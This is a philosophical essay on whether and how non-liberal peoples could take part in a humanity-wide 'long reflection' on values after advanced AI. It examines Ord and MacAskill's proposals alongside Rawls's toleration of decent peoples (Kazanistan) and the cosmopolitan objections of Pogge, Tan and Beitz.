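# Including Non-Liberal Peoples in a Humanity-Wide Deliberation about Values

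## The proposed reflection and who would take part

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or much longer, in which humanity would work out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized the idea, MacAskill in podcast interviews in 2018 and Ord in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Both place it after a dangerous time in which new technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence, could destroy humanity or leave it secure and rich.

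Ord's brief passages on the subject leave open who would take part. This matters because, by some counts, most of humanity lives under autocratic government, and many citizens of liberal states hold non-liberal beliefs. A deliberation in the name of humanity has to include these people or explain why it does not. The same difficulty arises for any humanity-wide deliberation about values after advanced AI, which this report calls "global reflection".

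### Security first, then inquiry

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases: reach existential security, reflect, and then carry out whatever the reflection recommends. *What is existential security* quotes his definition of existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Existential risks include extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. In 80,000 Hours' March 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said that security comes first because only people alive now can secure the future, while later generations can consider what an ideal world would be.

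In the 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value, with extinction risk close to zero and no settlement of the stars in the meantime. If humanity lasts a billion years, that is 1/100,000 of its lifespan. He compared it to a person spending a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists lengths others have proposed, from centuries to millions of years.

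MacAskill proposes the reflection because people have often been wrong about morality. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery, and people today are probably making mistakes of similar size. MacAskill would therefore commit in advance only to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more time. He said it would be reckless to tell an AI system to find out what is right and then do it, even though he has sympathy for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. AI systems would supply arguments, but people would still make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually.

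Ord hopes for a final answer about the best kind of future. He allows that there may be no moral truth to find. In that case, the aim is the answer people would converge on under ideal reflection or, if they would not converge, "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". Humanity can act before the process finishes, but it needs enough confidence in the broad shape of its aim before each step that it might be unable to reverse.

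### The deep reflection

*For A Deep Reflection* (2026) proposes a variant that would not take millennia. It argues that AI-assisted inquiry might at some point make more progress in a few years than humans could make in 1,000, so a "deep reflection" need not cause a long delay. It repeats MacAskill's case for reflecting at all and adds dates. Settlers who had left for the stars a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and settlers who had left sixty years ago would have taken segregation.

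The essay also shows that a technical disagreement can have large consequences. In population ethics, totalism measures a population's value by its total welfare. Critical-level views instead add up how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold, so lives below it count as losses. If a billion people each have welfare 1 and the threshold is 2, that world's value is plus one billion under totalism and minus one billion under the critical-level view. Filling galaxies with such lives would therefore be wonderful under totalism but terrible under the critical-level view.

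*For A Deep Reflection* treats compressing the reflection mainly as a way to make better decisions, but compression would also change how people could take part. Over 10,000 years, some 500 generations could argue, convert and change their minds, whereas in five years machines would do most of the moral inquiry and most people could at best accept or reject the results. Stefan Torges's essay *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) gives one possible limit in its subtitle: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." A religious community that revises its teaching only by living with a new idea for a generation or two would not have time to do so.

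### Who "we" are

Ord writes that "we" will take our time to reflect on what "we" truly desire. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's close reading of Ord's chapter, asks who "we" refers to and guesses that it means a species-wide elite.

Ord's remarks elsewhere suggest a more open process. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he said that many people would have other projects, but that there would be "a public conversation that people could join and participate in if they wished". In his book he compares the reflection to the Renaissance, an intellectual project that ran for centuries while ordinary life went on. The comparison also fits in a way he may not have intended, because most people alive during the Renaissance had no part in it. *Reading List Preview* raises the question of whether humanity can be said to have decided on it. MichaelA reads Ord as not expecting everyone to work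 on the question, and suggests that MacAskill's ten billion might be the interested half of a larger population, or might include people who contribute by keeping the economy going.

Letting people take part "if they wished" has the merit of forcing nobody, but it assumes that their government, family or clergy will let them speak, and that those who take part resemble those who stay away. Either assumption may be false. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that committed reflectors will see those who disagree as unreflective and so discount their views. Some believers also hold that the truth about how to live has already been revealed, so for them a few thousand years of open inquiry is hardly a neutral procedure.

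The proposal is not neutral either. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, Ord (2020) measures moral progress by the decline of persecution and the growth of personal freedom and political equality, and remarks that parts of the world "have barely begun the journey". He may well be right, but a delegate from one of those places would join the conversation already judged to be behind on a question that the conversation is supposed to examine.

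He told 80,000 Hours that the discussion should track the truth and reach a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than being a political battle that ends wherever the present balance of power leaves it. He also said that the conversation has already begun among moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals.

### Why exclusion costs more here

People who lose in ordinary politics can still win the next election, wait for the policy to fail, or leave. When Louis XIV outlawed French Protestantism in 1685, Huguenots went to Amsterdam, London and Berlin. Lock-in, in which nobody can any longer change one set of values or institutions, takes these options away. *Is optimal reflection competitive with extinction risk* describes it as permanently foreclosing all other futures. If the locked-in values or institutions govern all of humanity and all the space it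 can reach, dissenters will have nowhere else to go.

MacAskill mentioned an arrangement that would leave people some ways to opt out. The universe would be divided into ten billion shares, perhaps a thousand galaxies for each person now alive, and people could trade. He thought the outcome would be pretty good but possibly not the best, since many owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. However, the division would itself bind everybody, and giving equal shares to individuals is already contested. A community that holds its land and law in common would receive nothing as a community.

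Ord suggests that, as a safeguard, humanity could delay its own ability to choose options that close off many others, or require a large supermajority for them. The effect of a supermajority rule would depend on whether it counted people or states. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population but only two of the 193 seats in the United Nations, so they could block a two-thirds vote of people but would fall far short of blocking a two-thirds vote of states.

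Philosophers who work on these questions know that legitimacy is a problem. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) list legitimacy and democracy among the values that seem at first to conflict with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Yet in *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) looked for work on whether to divide the future among people or combine their preferences, and found no real discussion.

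### Taking part, being represented, being bound

A person can take part in a global reflection, be represented in it, or be bound by its result, and talk of "including everyone" tends to conflate them. People take part when they offer reasons that could change the outcome. They are represented when someone else puts forward their interests or convictions, with or without their permission. They are bound when the result governs what they may do, whatever they think of it.

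People often stand in one of these relations without the others. Ord told Fitch that legislatures could reserve seats for ombudspersons who speak for future generations. People not yet born would then be represented without taking part. MacAskill's AI advisers would take part in a limited sense but have no vote. Anyone who ignores Ord's public conversation is still bound by its result.

People have a complaint about being left out of the reflection only if it binds them. If it only produced books, letting anyone join would be enough, but it would restrict people even while it lasted. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that many of those who live through it would have to give up gains for the sake of a distant posterity, and that only authoritarian institutions could stop individuals and groups from breaking away. His second claim is speculative, since nobody knows how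 tempting breaking away would be in a rich and secure world. The first is hard to deny if the reflection forbids anything that people want to do. People could also be bound before any reflection starts. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. Peoples outside such a coalition would have to live with what it built.

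### Governments, traditions and persons

"Non-liberal peoples" is also ambiguous. It can refer to non-liberal governments, such as Saudi Arabia's, where the king appoints the national consultative assembly and the Basic Law of 1992 names the Quran and the Sunna as the constitution. It can also refer to traditions of thought, which do not follow borders. One strand of Confucian political philosophy ranks rule by the wise and virtuous above the equal vote, and it has adherents in South Korea and Taiwan, which hold free elections.

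The participants could also be the individuals who live under such a government or within such a tradition. One Saudi may want a vote while her neighbour is content with the monarchy, and the king's delegate could accurately represent at most one of them.

The Old Order Amish are a non-liberal minority in the liberal United States. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas dissented in part because the court had heard from only one of the three children concerned. A reflection among states would include the Saudi delegate but overlook the Amish. If traditions sent the delegates, Amish elders might be included, but the two children who had not testified would still not be heard.

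### The vocabulary of the debate

Most of the terms in this debate come from John Rawls (1921–2002), the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice*, *Political Liberalism* and *The Law of Peoples*.

A *liberal society*, in his sense, guarantees its members basic rights such as freedom of conscience, speech and association, gives those rights priority over other social aims, and ensures that everyone has the means to use them. A society can hold elections and still not be liberal, for example if the elected government jails its critics.

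A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious, philosophical or moral view about what gives life value. Sunni Islam, Catholicism and utilitarianism are examples. Rawls thought that free people would always disagree about such doctrines, and that this was not a sign of stupidity or bad faith.

*Public reason* is the requirement to justify political decisions by reasons that others can accept even if they hold different religious, moral or philosophical doctrines. For example, a legislator who wants shops to close on Sundays could meet this requirement by arguing that workers need a common day of rest, but not by arguing that God commands it. Rawls applied the requirement mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice.

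An *overlapping consensus* is agreement on the same principles by people who support them for different reasons. A Christian may favour religious toleration because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and a sceptic because he thinks nobody knows which faith is true. Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. Such a truce is close to the outcome Ord wants to avoid.

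The *original position* is a thought experiment in which parties choose principles without knowing specifically whom or what they represent. For example, someone who might turn out to belong to any religion has a reason to protect all religions.

The long reflection looks odd beside these ideas because Rawls looked for terms on which people could live together without agreeing about the good, whereas Ord hopes that they will eventually agree about it. MacAskill's search for a goal that many value systems can endorse is closer to an overlapping consensus. Neither Rawls nor his critics Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz wrote about such a reflection, so any account of what their theories imply for it is a reconstruction.

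Rawls held that liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones, meaning non-liberal societies that are peaceful, secure basic human rights and consult their members. Cosmopolitans such as Pogge and Beitz, who take individuals to be the basic units of moral concern, object that respecting a people can harm the individuals in it. Jürgen Habermas argued in his discourse ethics that a norm is valid only if those subject to it could accept it in free argument among equals, and Rainer Forst reworked this idea into a right to justification. Charles Taylor and Abdullahi An-Na'im look for shared norms that each religious or cultural tradition can accept for its own reasons. Postcolonial and decolonial critics distrust the invitation to deliberate, because European empires also appealed to universal reason when they ruled the peoples who would now be invited.

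## Rawls's case for tolerating decent non-liberal peoples

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asked whether a liberal democracy should want every other country to become liberal, and what it may do to bring that about. He concluded that it should accept some non-liberal societies as equals and leave them to change in their own way. He worked out principles for a liberal people's foreign policy, then checked whether a non-liberal people could reasonably accept them. He meant this check to give liberal peoples some assurance that their terms also look fair from a non-liberal point of view, not to advise non-liberal peoples on how to govern themselves.

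### Five types of society

Rawls sorts societies into five types.

| Type | What marks it | Member of the Society of Peoples? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A constitutional democracy that secures equal basic rights | Yes |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful, respects human rights and consults its members | Yes |
| Outlaw state | Wages war for its own interests or violates human rights | No |
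| Burdened society | Its history, poverty or social conditions make a liberal or decent regime very hard to achieve | No, though members owe it assistance |
| Benevolent absolutism | Honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful political role | No, though it may defend itself |

By Rawls's definition, a people is not decent if its monarch treats his subjects kindly but never consults them. Rawls describes only one kind of decent people in detail, the "decent hierarchical people", but allows that there may be other kinds. He does not claim that any exist, and he adds that by very high standards no reasonably just democracies exist either.

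### Why peoples, and not states or persons

International lawyers traditionally conceived of states as having a right to go to war for their own interests and to do as they liked with the population inside their borders. Rawls rejects both rights. An actor that cares only about power, territory and prestige might sign a fair treaty, but it would break the treaty as soon as doing so served those ends.

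Rawls defines a liberal people as having a government that answers to its citizens, what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies" among those citizens, and a moral character. It offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when it could profit by cheating, provided the others do the same.

Several philosophers have suggested a global original position, in which the parties would represent all individual people on earth rather than peoples. These parties would presumably give everyone the full set of liberal rights. Rawls objects that a liberal people's foreign policy would then be to make all other societies liberal. He wanted to determine whether only liberal societies are acceptable, so he refuses to assume it at the start. However, his own starting point isn't neutral either, since representatives of peoples will naturally protect the independence of peoples.

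In an earlier essay, also titled *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1993) was more tentative. He said that it was not initially clear which starting point to choose and that philosophers should try the alternatives. He began with peoples partly because they already exist all over the world as bodies with governments, and any workable principles would have to win over their public opinion.

Leif Wenar has given a reason for starting with peoples rather than individuals that fits better with the rest of Rawls's method. According to *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples* (Katzer, 2022), Wenar's argument is that Rawls builds principles of justice from ideas people already share in public life. Citizens of a democracy, for example, share the idea that they are free and equal. The world's public culture contains many ideas about how peoples should treat each other, but few about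 how individuals across the world should. The argument holds only as long as this remains true.

### The agreement among liberal peoples

Rawls uses the original position once inside a liberal society, where the parties represent citizens, once among liberal peoples and once among decent peoples.

Among liberal peoples, each party represents a whole people. The parties know that their societies are liberal and that conditions allow democracy to work. They do not know the size of their territory or population, their strength compared with others, or their natural resources. Each wants to protect its people's independence, security, territory, civil liberties and well-being. Each also cares about its people's self-respect, which includes recognition by other peoples as an equal.

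They consider eight principles, which Rawls takes from the history of international law:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in each other's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence, but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
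7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

The fourth principle needs exceptions for outlaw states, and Rawls admits that the eighth is especially controversial.

In Rawls's domestic theory, the parties choose between rival conceptions of justice, whereas in the international case they reflect on the eight principles, see no reason to depart from them, and debate only how to interpret them. The exercise therefore checks familiar principles more than it derives new ones. Liberal peoples would still reject some alternatives, such as a right to make war for territory or glory. They would also reject the utilitarian principle of maximizing total welfare, since no people will accept hardship merely because another people gains more from it.

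### The criteria of decency

Rawls sets two criteria for a decent hierarchical people. The first is that it has no aggressive aims and pursues its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means. It may seek wider influence, but only in ways that respect the independence of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties.

The second criterion concerns its legal system and has three parts:

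- (a) The law secures human rights for all members of the people. Rawls's list is short and leaves out, for example, an equal right to vote.
- (b) The law imposes genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory. Members recognize these duties as fitting their shared idea of justice and do not experience them as mere commands backed by force.
- (c) Judges and other officials sincerely, and not unreasonably, believe that a "common good idea of justice" guides the law. They must be willing to defend the law's demands in public.

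A "common good idea of justice" takes account of what the society regards as the fundamental interests of all its members, though it need not treat them as equal citizens. It requires a "decent consultation hierarchy", a set of bodies through which the government hears the different groups in society before it decides.

Rawls allows a decent society to give an established faith privileges, but it must not persecute any other religion or stop its followers from practising in peace. Because religious freedom may be unequal, the society must also allow emigration and help those who want to leave.

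Rawls sets out these criteria without deducing them from anything more basic. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept a people that met them, so liberals are the ones who initially judge whether a people is decent.

### Kazanistan

Kazanistan is the imaginary Muslim people that Rawls uses to show what a decent society might look like. Islam is the favoured religion, and only Muslims can hold the higher political and judicial offices. People of other faiths have most other civic rights and can worship without fear. The government also lets them reach senior ranks in the armed forces, partly to strengthen their loyalty. Kazanistan's theologians interpret jihad in a spiritual and moral sense, and its rulers have not sought an empire. Rawls thinks such a country is not far-fetched, and cites the Ottoman Empire's toleration of Jews and Christians.

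Kazanistan's government consults its people as members of groups rather than as individuals with one vote each. Rawls's rationale for this, borrowed from Hegel, is that citizens who vote as separate individuals tend to think of their private economic interests, whereas members of a group with its own representatives will consider the broader interests of political life.

The consultation hierarchy follows six guidelines:

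1. The government must consult all groups.
2. Every member of the people must belong to a group.
3. Each group must have a body to represent it, which includes some of the group's own members who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views of every body they have consulted. Officials must explain and justify the decision if called upon.
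5. The decision should follow the people's special priorities. One of Kazanistan's is to be a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities must fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the terms on which each group cooperates must be explicit and fair.

Representatives meet in assemblies where they can object to government policy. The government has to reply and cannot dismiss dissenters as incompetent. If the reply does not satisfy the dissenters, they can protest again, provided they explain why, and they should then receive a fuller answer. In Rawls's story, such dissent has led to important reforms in the rights and role of women.

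A religious minority in Kazanistan can therefore make the rulers listen and give reasons, and its views may influence the outcome, but it cannot outvote or remove the rulers. Rawls describes how the rulers consult but does not explain how they came to power. He calls his remarks about decent societies conceptual. He asks whether we can imagine such a society and, if so, whether we would tolerate it. Some writers hold that only full democratic rights reliably prevent violations of human rights. Rawls does not argue against them and says they may be right. If they are, no real society will stay like Kazanistan for long.

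### Decent peoples accept the same principles

Rawls then puts representatives of decent peoples in an original position of their own. Their peoples do not wage aggressive war, so the representatives can accept an equal footing with others as fair. Their idea of justice commits them to protecting the human rights and the good of those they represent. They also want security, independence, trade, and assistance in times of need. Rawls concludes that they would adopt the same eight principles.

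Rawls counts peoples as decent only if they are peaceful and respect human rights, so their acceptance of the principles is hardly surprising. They also consider the principles only after liberal peoples have settled them. Rawls argues that this origin does not matter if the principles require of a people only what it can grant without accepting an inferior position.

Rawls argues that a society can consistently demand equality abroad while denying it at home, because peoples can be equals in their dealings with each other whatever their internal arrangements. He compares this to a government consulting the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a question of policy, although only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy.

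### What toleration demands

Rawls asks liberal peoples to do more than put up with decent non-liberal peoples. They must not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent people change its ways, and they must recognize it as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples. As members, liberal and decent peoples owe each other public reasons for what they do.

Liberal peoples should not offer rewards for liberalizing either. Rawls thinks an organization like the United Nations would set its members against each other by doing so. He also thinks it unreasonable for a liberal government to pay subsidies for this purpose. Private citizens may raise money for it, and a decent people that wants to reform may ask for a loan on the same terms as any other borrower. Liberals may still criticize decent societies freely.

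Katzer points out that Rawls does not always stick to this demanding idea. When Rawls answers opponents, he often writes as if the alternative to toleration were force. Katzer still prefers the demanding reading because Rawls states it explicitly and accepts what it implies about incentives. The distinction matters because a good argument against invading Kazanistan or imposing sanctions on it may not be a good argument against offering it money.

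### Three arguments for toleration

Rawls gives his reasons in several places. They can be set out as three arguments, of which the first is an analogy with toleration at home:

1. A liberal society respects its citizens' religious, philosophical and moral doctrines, provided they pursue them within a reasonable conception of justice.
2. A decent people organizes its society around such a doctrine, but follows a reasonable law in its dealings with other peoples.
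3. Therefore a liberal people should respect a decent people.

Rawls put this most plainly in the 1993 essay, where he said that a law of peoples requiring every regime to be liberal would fail to express liberalism's own principle of toleration. The second premise is the weak point, because citizens of a democracy who would prefer a religious state still live under liberal institutions, whereas dissenters in Kazanistan have to live under a religious state.

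Kok-Chor Tan has pressed this objection, but Maffettone (2015, *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*) thinks Thomas Porter has answered it. On Porter's account, toleration at home and abroad rests on the same principle, that liberals owe a justification to non-liberals who are willing, for the right reasons, to comply with a liberal conception of justice. This explains why liberals owe Kazanistan terms it can accept, but it offers little to the Kazanistani dissenter.

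Rawls's second argument is about respect and self-determination:

1. It is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life.
2. A people needs room to run its own affairs if its members are to enjoy this good.
3. Denying respect to a people can wound its members and cause lasting resentment, so it requires strong reasons.
4. A decent people protects human rights, consults its members and answers dissent, so the obvious reasons for denying it respect do not apply.
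5. Therefore liberal peoples should respect decent peoples and let them decide their own future.

Rawls accepts that decent societies are unjust by liberal standards, but he thinks mutual respect among peoples outweighs this injustice. In Katzer's reconstruction, a liberal people has to weigh its wish for liberal institutions everywhere against other peoples' attachment to their own institutions. That attachment counts only where the society is a real system of cooperation that protects its members' good, so the argument does not extend to slave societies.

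The third argument is that respect helps reform:

1. Decent societies can reform themselves, because they allow dissent and their officials have to answer it.
2. Respect from outside encourages reform, while contempt or pressure may stifle it.
3. If liberal democracy is the better system, as Rawls believes, then peoples who feel respected are more likely to come to see its advantages.
4. Therefore even those who want decent peoples to become liberal should respect them as they are.

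The second premise is an empirical claim, and Rawls supports it with little besides a hypothetical reform in Kazanistan, a country he invented. The argument is also somewhat in tension with the other two, because a Kazanistani who learned that liberals respected her country in the hope of changing it might feel less respected.

### Later defences

Critics such as Pogge and Beitz suspect that Rawls kept his principles thin so that decent peoples could accept them. They ask why liberal peoples would not write a full set of liberal rights into the law between them. Samuel Freeman answers that liberal peoples do not need to, since each already guarantees these rights at home.

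Maffettone builds on Freeman's answer by arguing that writing liberal rights into international law would also take decisions away from liberal peoples themselves. Suppose all of them endorse Rawls's difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and make it part of the law of peoples. If the voters of one country later preferred another liberal view of economic justice, they would not be free to adopt it. Even basic liberties need local interpretation. A country that suffered repeated terrorist attacks might restrict speech that indirectly supports terrorists, and Maffettone thinks its own citizens should have the final say on this.

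This seems to be the best defence of Rawls's thin principles, because it appeals to something liberal peoples want for themselves and does not depend on any wish to accommodate Kazanistan. But it assumes that liberal rights are safe at home. A country that feared its own future governments might want an outside guarantee. Maffettone replies that such fears have no place at this stage of the theory, where Rawls supposes that all societies comply with their own principles, but this reply is less reassuring when the agreement might be permanent.

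Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney object instead that the idea of a decent people is incoherent. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls says that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a society united around one comprehensive doctrine. A decent people bases its idea of justice on such a doctrine, so, they argue, it must be oppressive. Maffettone answers that we need a standard of justice before we can call a use of power oppressive, and that using the liberal standard here assumes that every society ought to be liberal. He adds that Rawls was describing the deep disagreement that arises under free institutions, and that people who grow up under decent institutions may disagree less. If they do, it may be only because some of them never had the freedom to work out what they thought.

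David Reidy defends Rawls's short list of human rights by arguing that it covers only the rights that bind a state whether or not it consents, so states can still accept longer lists by treaty. Katzer objects that treaties come with informal pressure to sign and comply, for example when donors consider human rights in deciding who gets aid. Rawls's rule against incentives seems to forbid much of this pressure.

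Katzer also raises a more general difficulty with the appeal to self-determination, which usually means freedom from outside control. Many people would agree that a decent people should have this freedom, but Rawls has to show that mere incentives violate it too. That is harder, since a government that turns down a subsidy has made its own decision. Katzer argues that without coercion, the balance of reasons no longer clearly favours Rawls. The self-determination argument supports a ban on force and sanctions, but the ban on incentives has to rest mainly on the claim that incentives express disrespect.

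### What this would mean for a global reflection

In this reconstruction, the participants would be peoples. Kazanistan would take part as the equal of any democracy and would decide its position through its own consultation hierarchy. Its delegates would not have to concede at the outset that their country was behind, as Ord's measure of moral progress suggests.

Peoples with equal standing might not have equal votes, because Rawls allows them to agree to some inequalities in their common institutions, with larger peoples contributing more and accepting larger returns. In a reflection among peoples, as in one among states, the Amish would have no delegation of their own. Benevolent absolutisms and burdened societies would not be members either, although their populations are part of the humanity on whose behalf the reflection would be held.

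Under the third principle, peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them. Other peoples therefore could not reach a conclusion without Kazanistan and then apply it there. Nor could the deliberation impose one people's comprehensive doctrine on the rest. If most delegates became convinced of totalism and wanted every society to maximize total welfare, decent and liberal peoples would both be entitled to refuse, just as they refuse the utilitarian principle in the original position. They could refuse Islam on the same grounds, or the liberalism of Kant or Mill as a complete philosophy of life.

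The rule against incentives would also apply. If peoples were dividing up the galaxies, the democracies could not offer Kazanistan a bigger share in return for free elections.

It would be hard to justify permanently locking in either liberal institutions or the present ones in Kazanistan. Locking in liberal institutions would end its self-determination, while locking in the present ones would make permanent what Rawls regards as an injustice and rule out reform, the possibility of which is one of his reasons for tolerating Kazanistan.

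### Where the theory runs out

The parties in Rawls's original positions agree on how peoples should treat each other, but they never discuss what kind of future would be best, which is the question Ord wants answered. Once every people has a liberal or decent regime, Rawls sets no further goal for them to pursue together. He leaves spiritual questions to citizens because he thinks they are too important for politics to settle. In the 1993 essay, he also doubted that his ideas of justice could determine what humans owe to animals and the rest of nature, and he warned against expecting political justice to cover everything.

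A Rawlsian could reply that humanity doesn't need a common answer, because each people can pursue its own ends in its own territory. This would work for many disagreements, but not when one people sees another's ideal as a catastrophe. For example, neighbours with a critical-level view could see a galaxy settled on totalist lines that way. As long as the totalists kept the peace and respected human rights, Rawls's eight principles would give their neighbours no right to stop them. Whether that is the right result depends on which view of population ethics is true, and Rawls designed his theory to avoid such questions.

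Some decisions cannot be divided this way. If the reflection requires that nobody settle the stars until it ends, one people that leaves for them early decides for everyone. Rawls acknowledged that peoples may have final ends that set them against each other without compromise, and that no philosophical argument is certain to convince both sides. He wrote that this may lead to an impasse and then war, as it did between the North and South of the United States.

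## The cosmopolitan case against Rawls's toleration

Some of the best-known cosmopolitans, who put individuals before peoples, came to this view through Rawls's own work. In *A Theory of Justice*, he argued that nobody deserves a worse start in life because of race, sex or family wealth. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, Rawls's former doctoral student, thought being born in Chad rather than Norway was just as arbitrary, so they wanted to apply Rawls's principles of justice to the whole world. Rawls declined to do this in *The Law of Peoples*.

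In *Rawls's Law of peoples*, Beitz (2000) wrote that the main theoretical difference between Rawls and cosmopolitans is that Rawls tends to treat whole societies as moral agents, with their own interests and responsibility for what they do over time. Beitz considered Rawls's book a powerful challenge to cosmopolitanism, because cosmopolitanism would lose much of its point if Rawls could reach the same policies from more conservative premises. But he suspected that the policies would differ more than Rawls suggested, especially on human rights and the distribution of wealth.

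The cosmopolitan objection to toleration itself is about dissenters. Kok-Chor Tan, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed it at the greatest length. In *International Toleration*, Tan (2005) says that cosmopolitans are worried about people in decent societies who want to be treated as free and equal but whose governments refuse, while liberal peoples have promised not to take sides. He says cosmopolitans do not demand that everyone think of themselves as free and equal.

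### The analogy with toleration at home

Rawls argued that a liberal people should respect a decent people much as a liberal state respects its citizens' religions. Tan replies that a liberal state does not tolerate challenges to liberal justice itself. It lets the Catholic Church reserve the priesthood for men, but would not let Catholics deny women the vote. Rawls agreed, writing in *Political Liberalism* that if some citizens insist that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil strife, the others may have no alternative but to deny it. Yet he would tolerate a rule in Kazanistan, his imagined decent society, that he would not tolerate at home: only Muslims may hold high office. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why non-liberals at home should not get the accommodation Rawls gives decent societies.

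Tan adds that someone who leaves a church still has her country, language and legal rights, whereas someone who leaves Kazanistan loses most of these and may find no other country that will admit her.

Responding to Rawls's 1993 essay, Pogge (1994), in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, offers a diagnosis of where Rawls went wrong. He separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- A liberal world order will leave room for some non-liberal countries.
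- It would be illiberal to impose a liberal world order on a world in which many peoples reject liberal values.

Pogge accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Two neighbours can both have their way if one wants to be a Catholic and the other an atheist, but not if one wants the United States to be organized like the Catholic Church and the other wants a liberal state. Similarly, Algerians could have a religious state while Americans kept their democracy, but the rules for the whole world cannot follow both the Koran and liberal principles. Pogge thinks that when both sides cannot have their way, liberals should support their own principles. He complains that under Rawls's scheme the hierarchical peoples get the law they like best, while the liberals give up some important human rights to be tolerant.

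A Rawlsian could use Pogge's example against him. If liberals refuse to compromise at home because a country can have only one constitution, that reason does not apply across borders, since Canada and Kazanistan can each have their own. Maffettone's *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* adds that the duty to justify terms to cooperative non-liberals, on which Porter bases toleration, can conflict abroad with the wish for every society to be just by liberal standards. On this reading, Rawls recognized the difference between a religion and a constitution but judged that the duty should prevail when a society is decent.

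This seems to answer the charge of inconsistency. It is a weaker answer to a Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be a senior judge, because she also lives under only one constitution and cannot have her way. Whether her complaint counts against tolerating Kazanistan depends on whether liberals owe a justification to her or to her people, and the analogy with toleration at home does not settle that.

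Pogge's position also has a difficulty, because his first claim leaves room for fewer countries than it seems to. He says committed liberals would want everyone in the world to have freedom of speech, democratic political rights and equal liberty of conscience. A country that granted all of these would hardly be non-liberal. It might have an established church, as Denmark does, but it could not be much like Kazanistan.

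### If the parties represented persons

Pogge also doubts that delegates of liberal peoples would leave free speech and democratic rights out of the law they write for each other. Rawls answered that the delegates cannot know that non-liberal societies are a proper target for sanctions until they have worked out this law. Tan thinks this begs the question, because a theory of justice should determine what we tolerate. The delegates therefore cannot leave rights out for the sake of toleration before they know what justice requires. Tan reports a similar complaint from Beitz, that Rawls gives too much weight to a "pre-theoretical" belief about toleration that the theory was supposed to test.

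Freeman replies to the critics that liberal peoples already guarantee these rights at home, but would still insist on basic human rights everywhere, because a government that brutalizes its own population endangers its neighbours. Tan grants that this may be true of delegates who represent peoples, but argues that the delegates should represent persons.

Pogge has an argument for this that starts from Rawls's own domestic theory:

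1. In the domestic original position, the parties represent individuals. They want just institutions because of what such institutions do for those individuals.
2. Suppose they learn that their society is one of many, and that they must instruct a delegate who will help to write the law of peoples.
3. They would tell the delegate to protect just institutions at home. But they would also tell her to consider anything else in the law that affected the individuals they represent, such as how rich their society will be.
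4. The delegate should therefore serve the interests of persons.

Rawls's delegates do not have these instructions. Pogge (2004), in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, says that the domestic theory gives weight only to the interests of individuals, and the international theory gives those interests no weight. His claim about the international theory is too strong if it is about the theory's content, since Rawls's law of peoples includes human rights, which protect individuals. It is more plausible as a description of whom the parties represent.

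In a global original position, the parties would not know the country, religion, sex or rank of the people they represent. Tan thinks they would choose liberal rights for everyone in the world. This choice is like buying insurance. A party might represent a devout Muslim in Kazanistan who is content with its laws. If Kazanistan became liberal, he could still pray, fast and follow his scholars. Or the party might represent the Christian who wants to be a judge but can't under the present law unless she converts. Liberal rights appear to take little from him and give her a great deal, so a cautious party would choose them.

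Rawls objected that this would make the basis of the law of peoples "too narrow". The set-up already treats people as free and equal individuals, each with a separate claim, so the parties predictably choose a world of liberal democracies. A decent people may think of persons first as members of groups with duties to one another, and could reasonably reject the whole procedure.

This is the most serious reply to the cosmopolitans, and the insurance reasoning shows where it applies. The devout Muslim does lose something if Kazanistan becomes liberal, because he no longer lives or raises his children in a state that publicly upholds God's law. This loss is small only if the freedom to revise one's beliefs matters more than living in a community that holds to them. Tan says this freedom is "surely" in any person's interests, but many believers would disagree, since they see little value in being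 free to give up what they believe is the truth.

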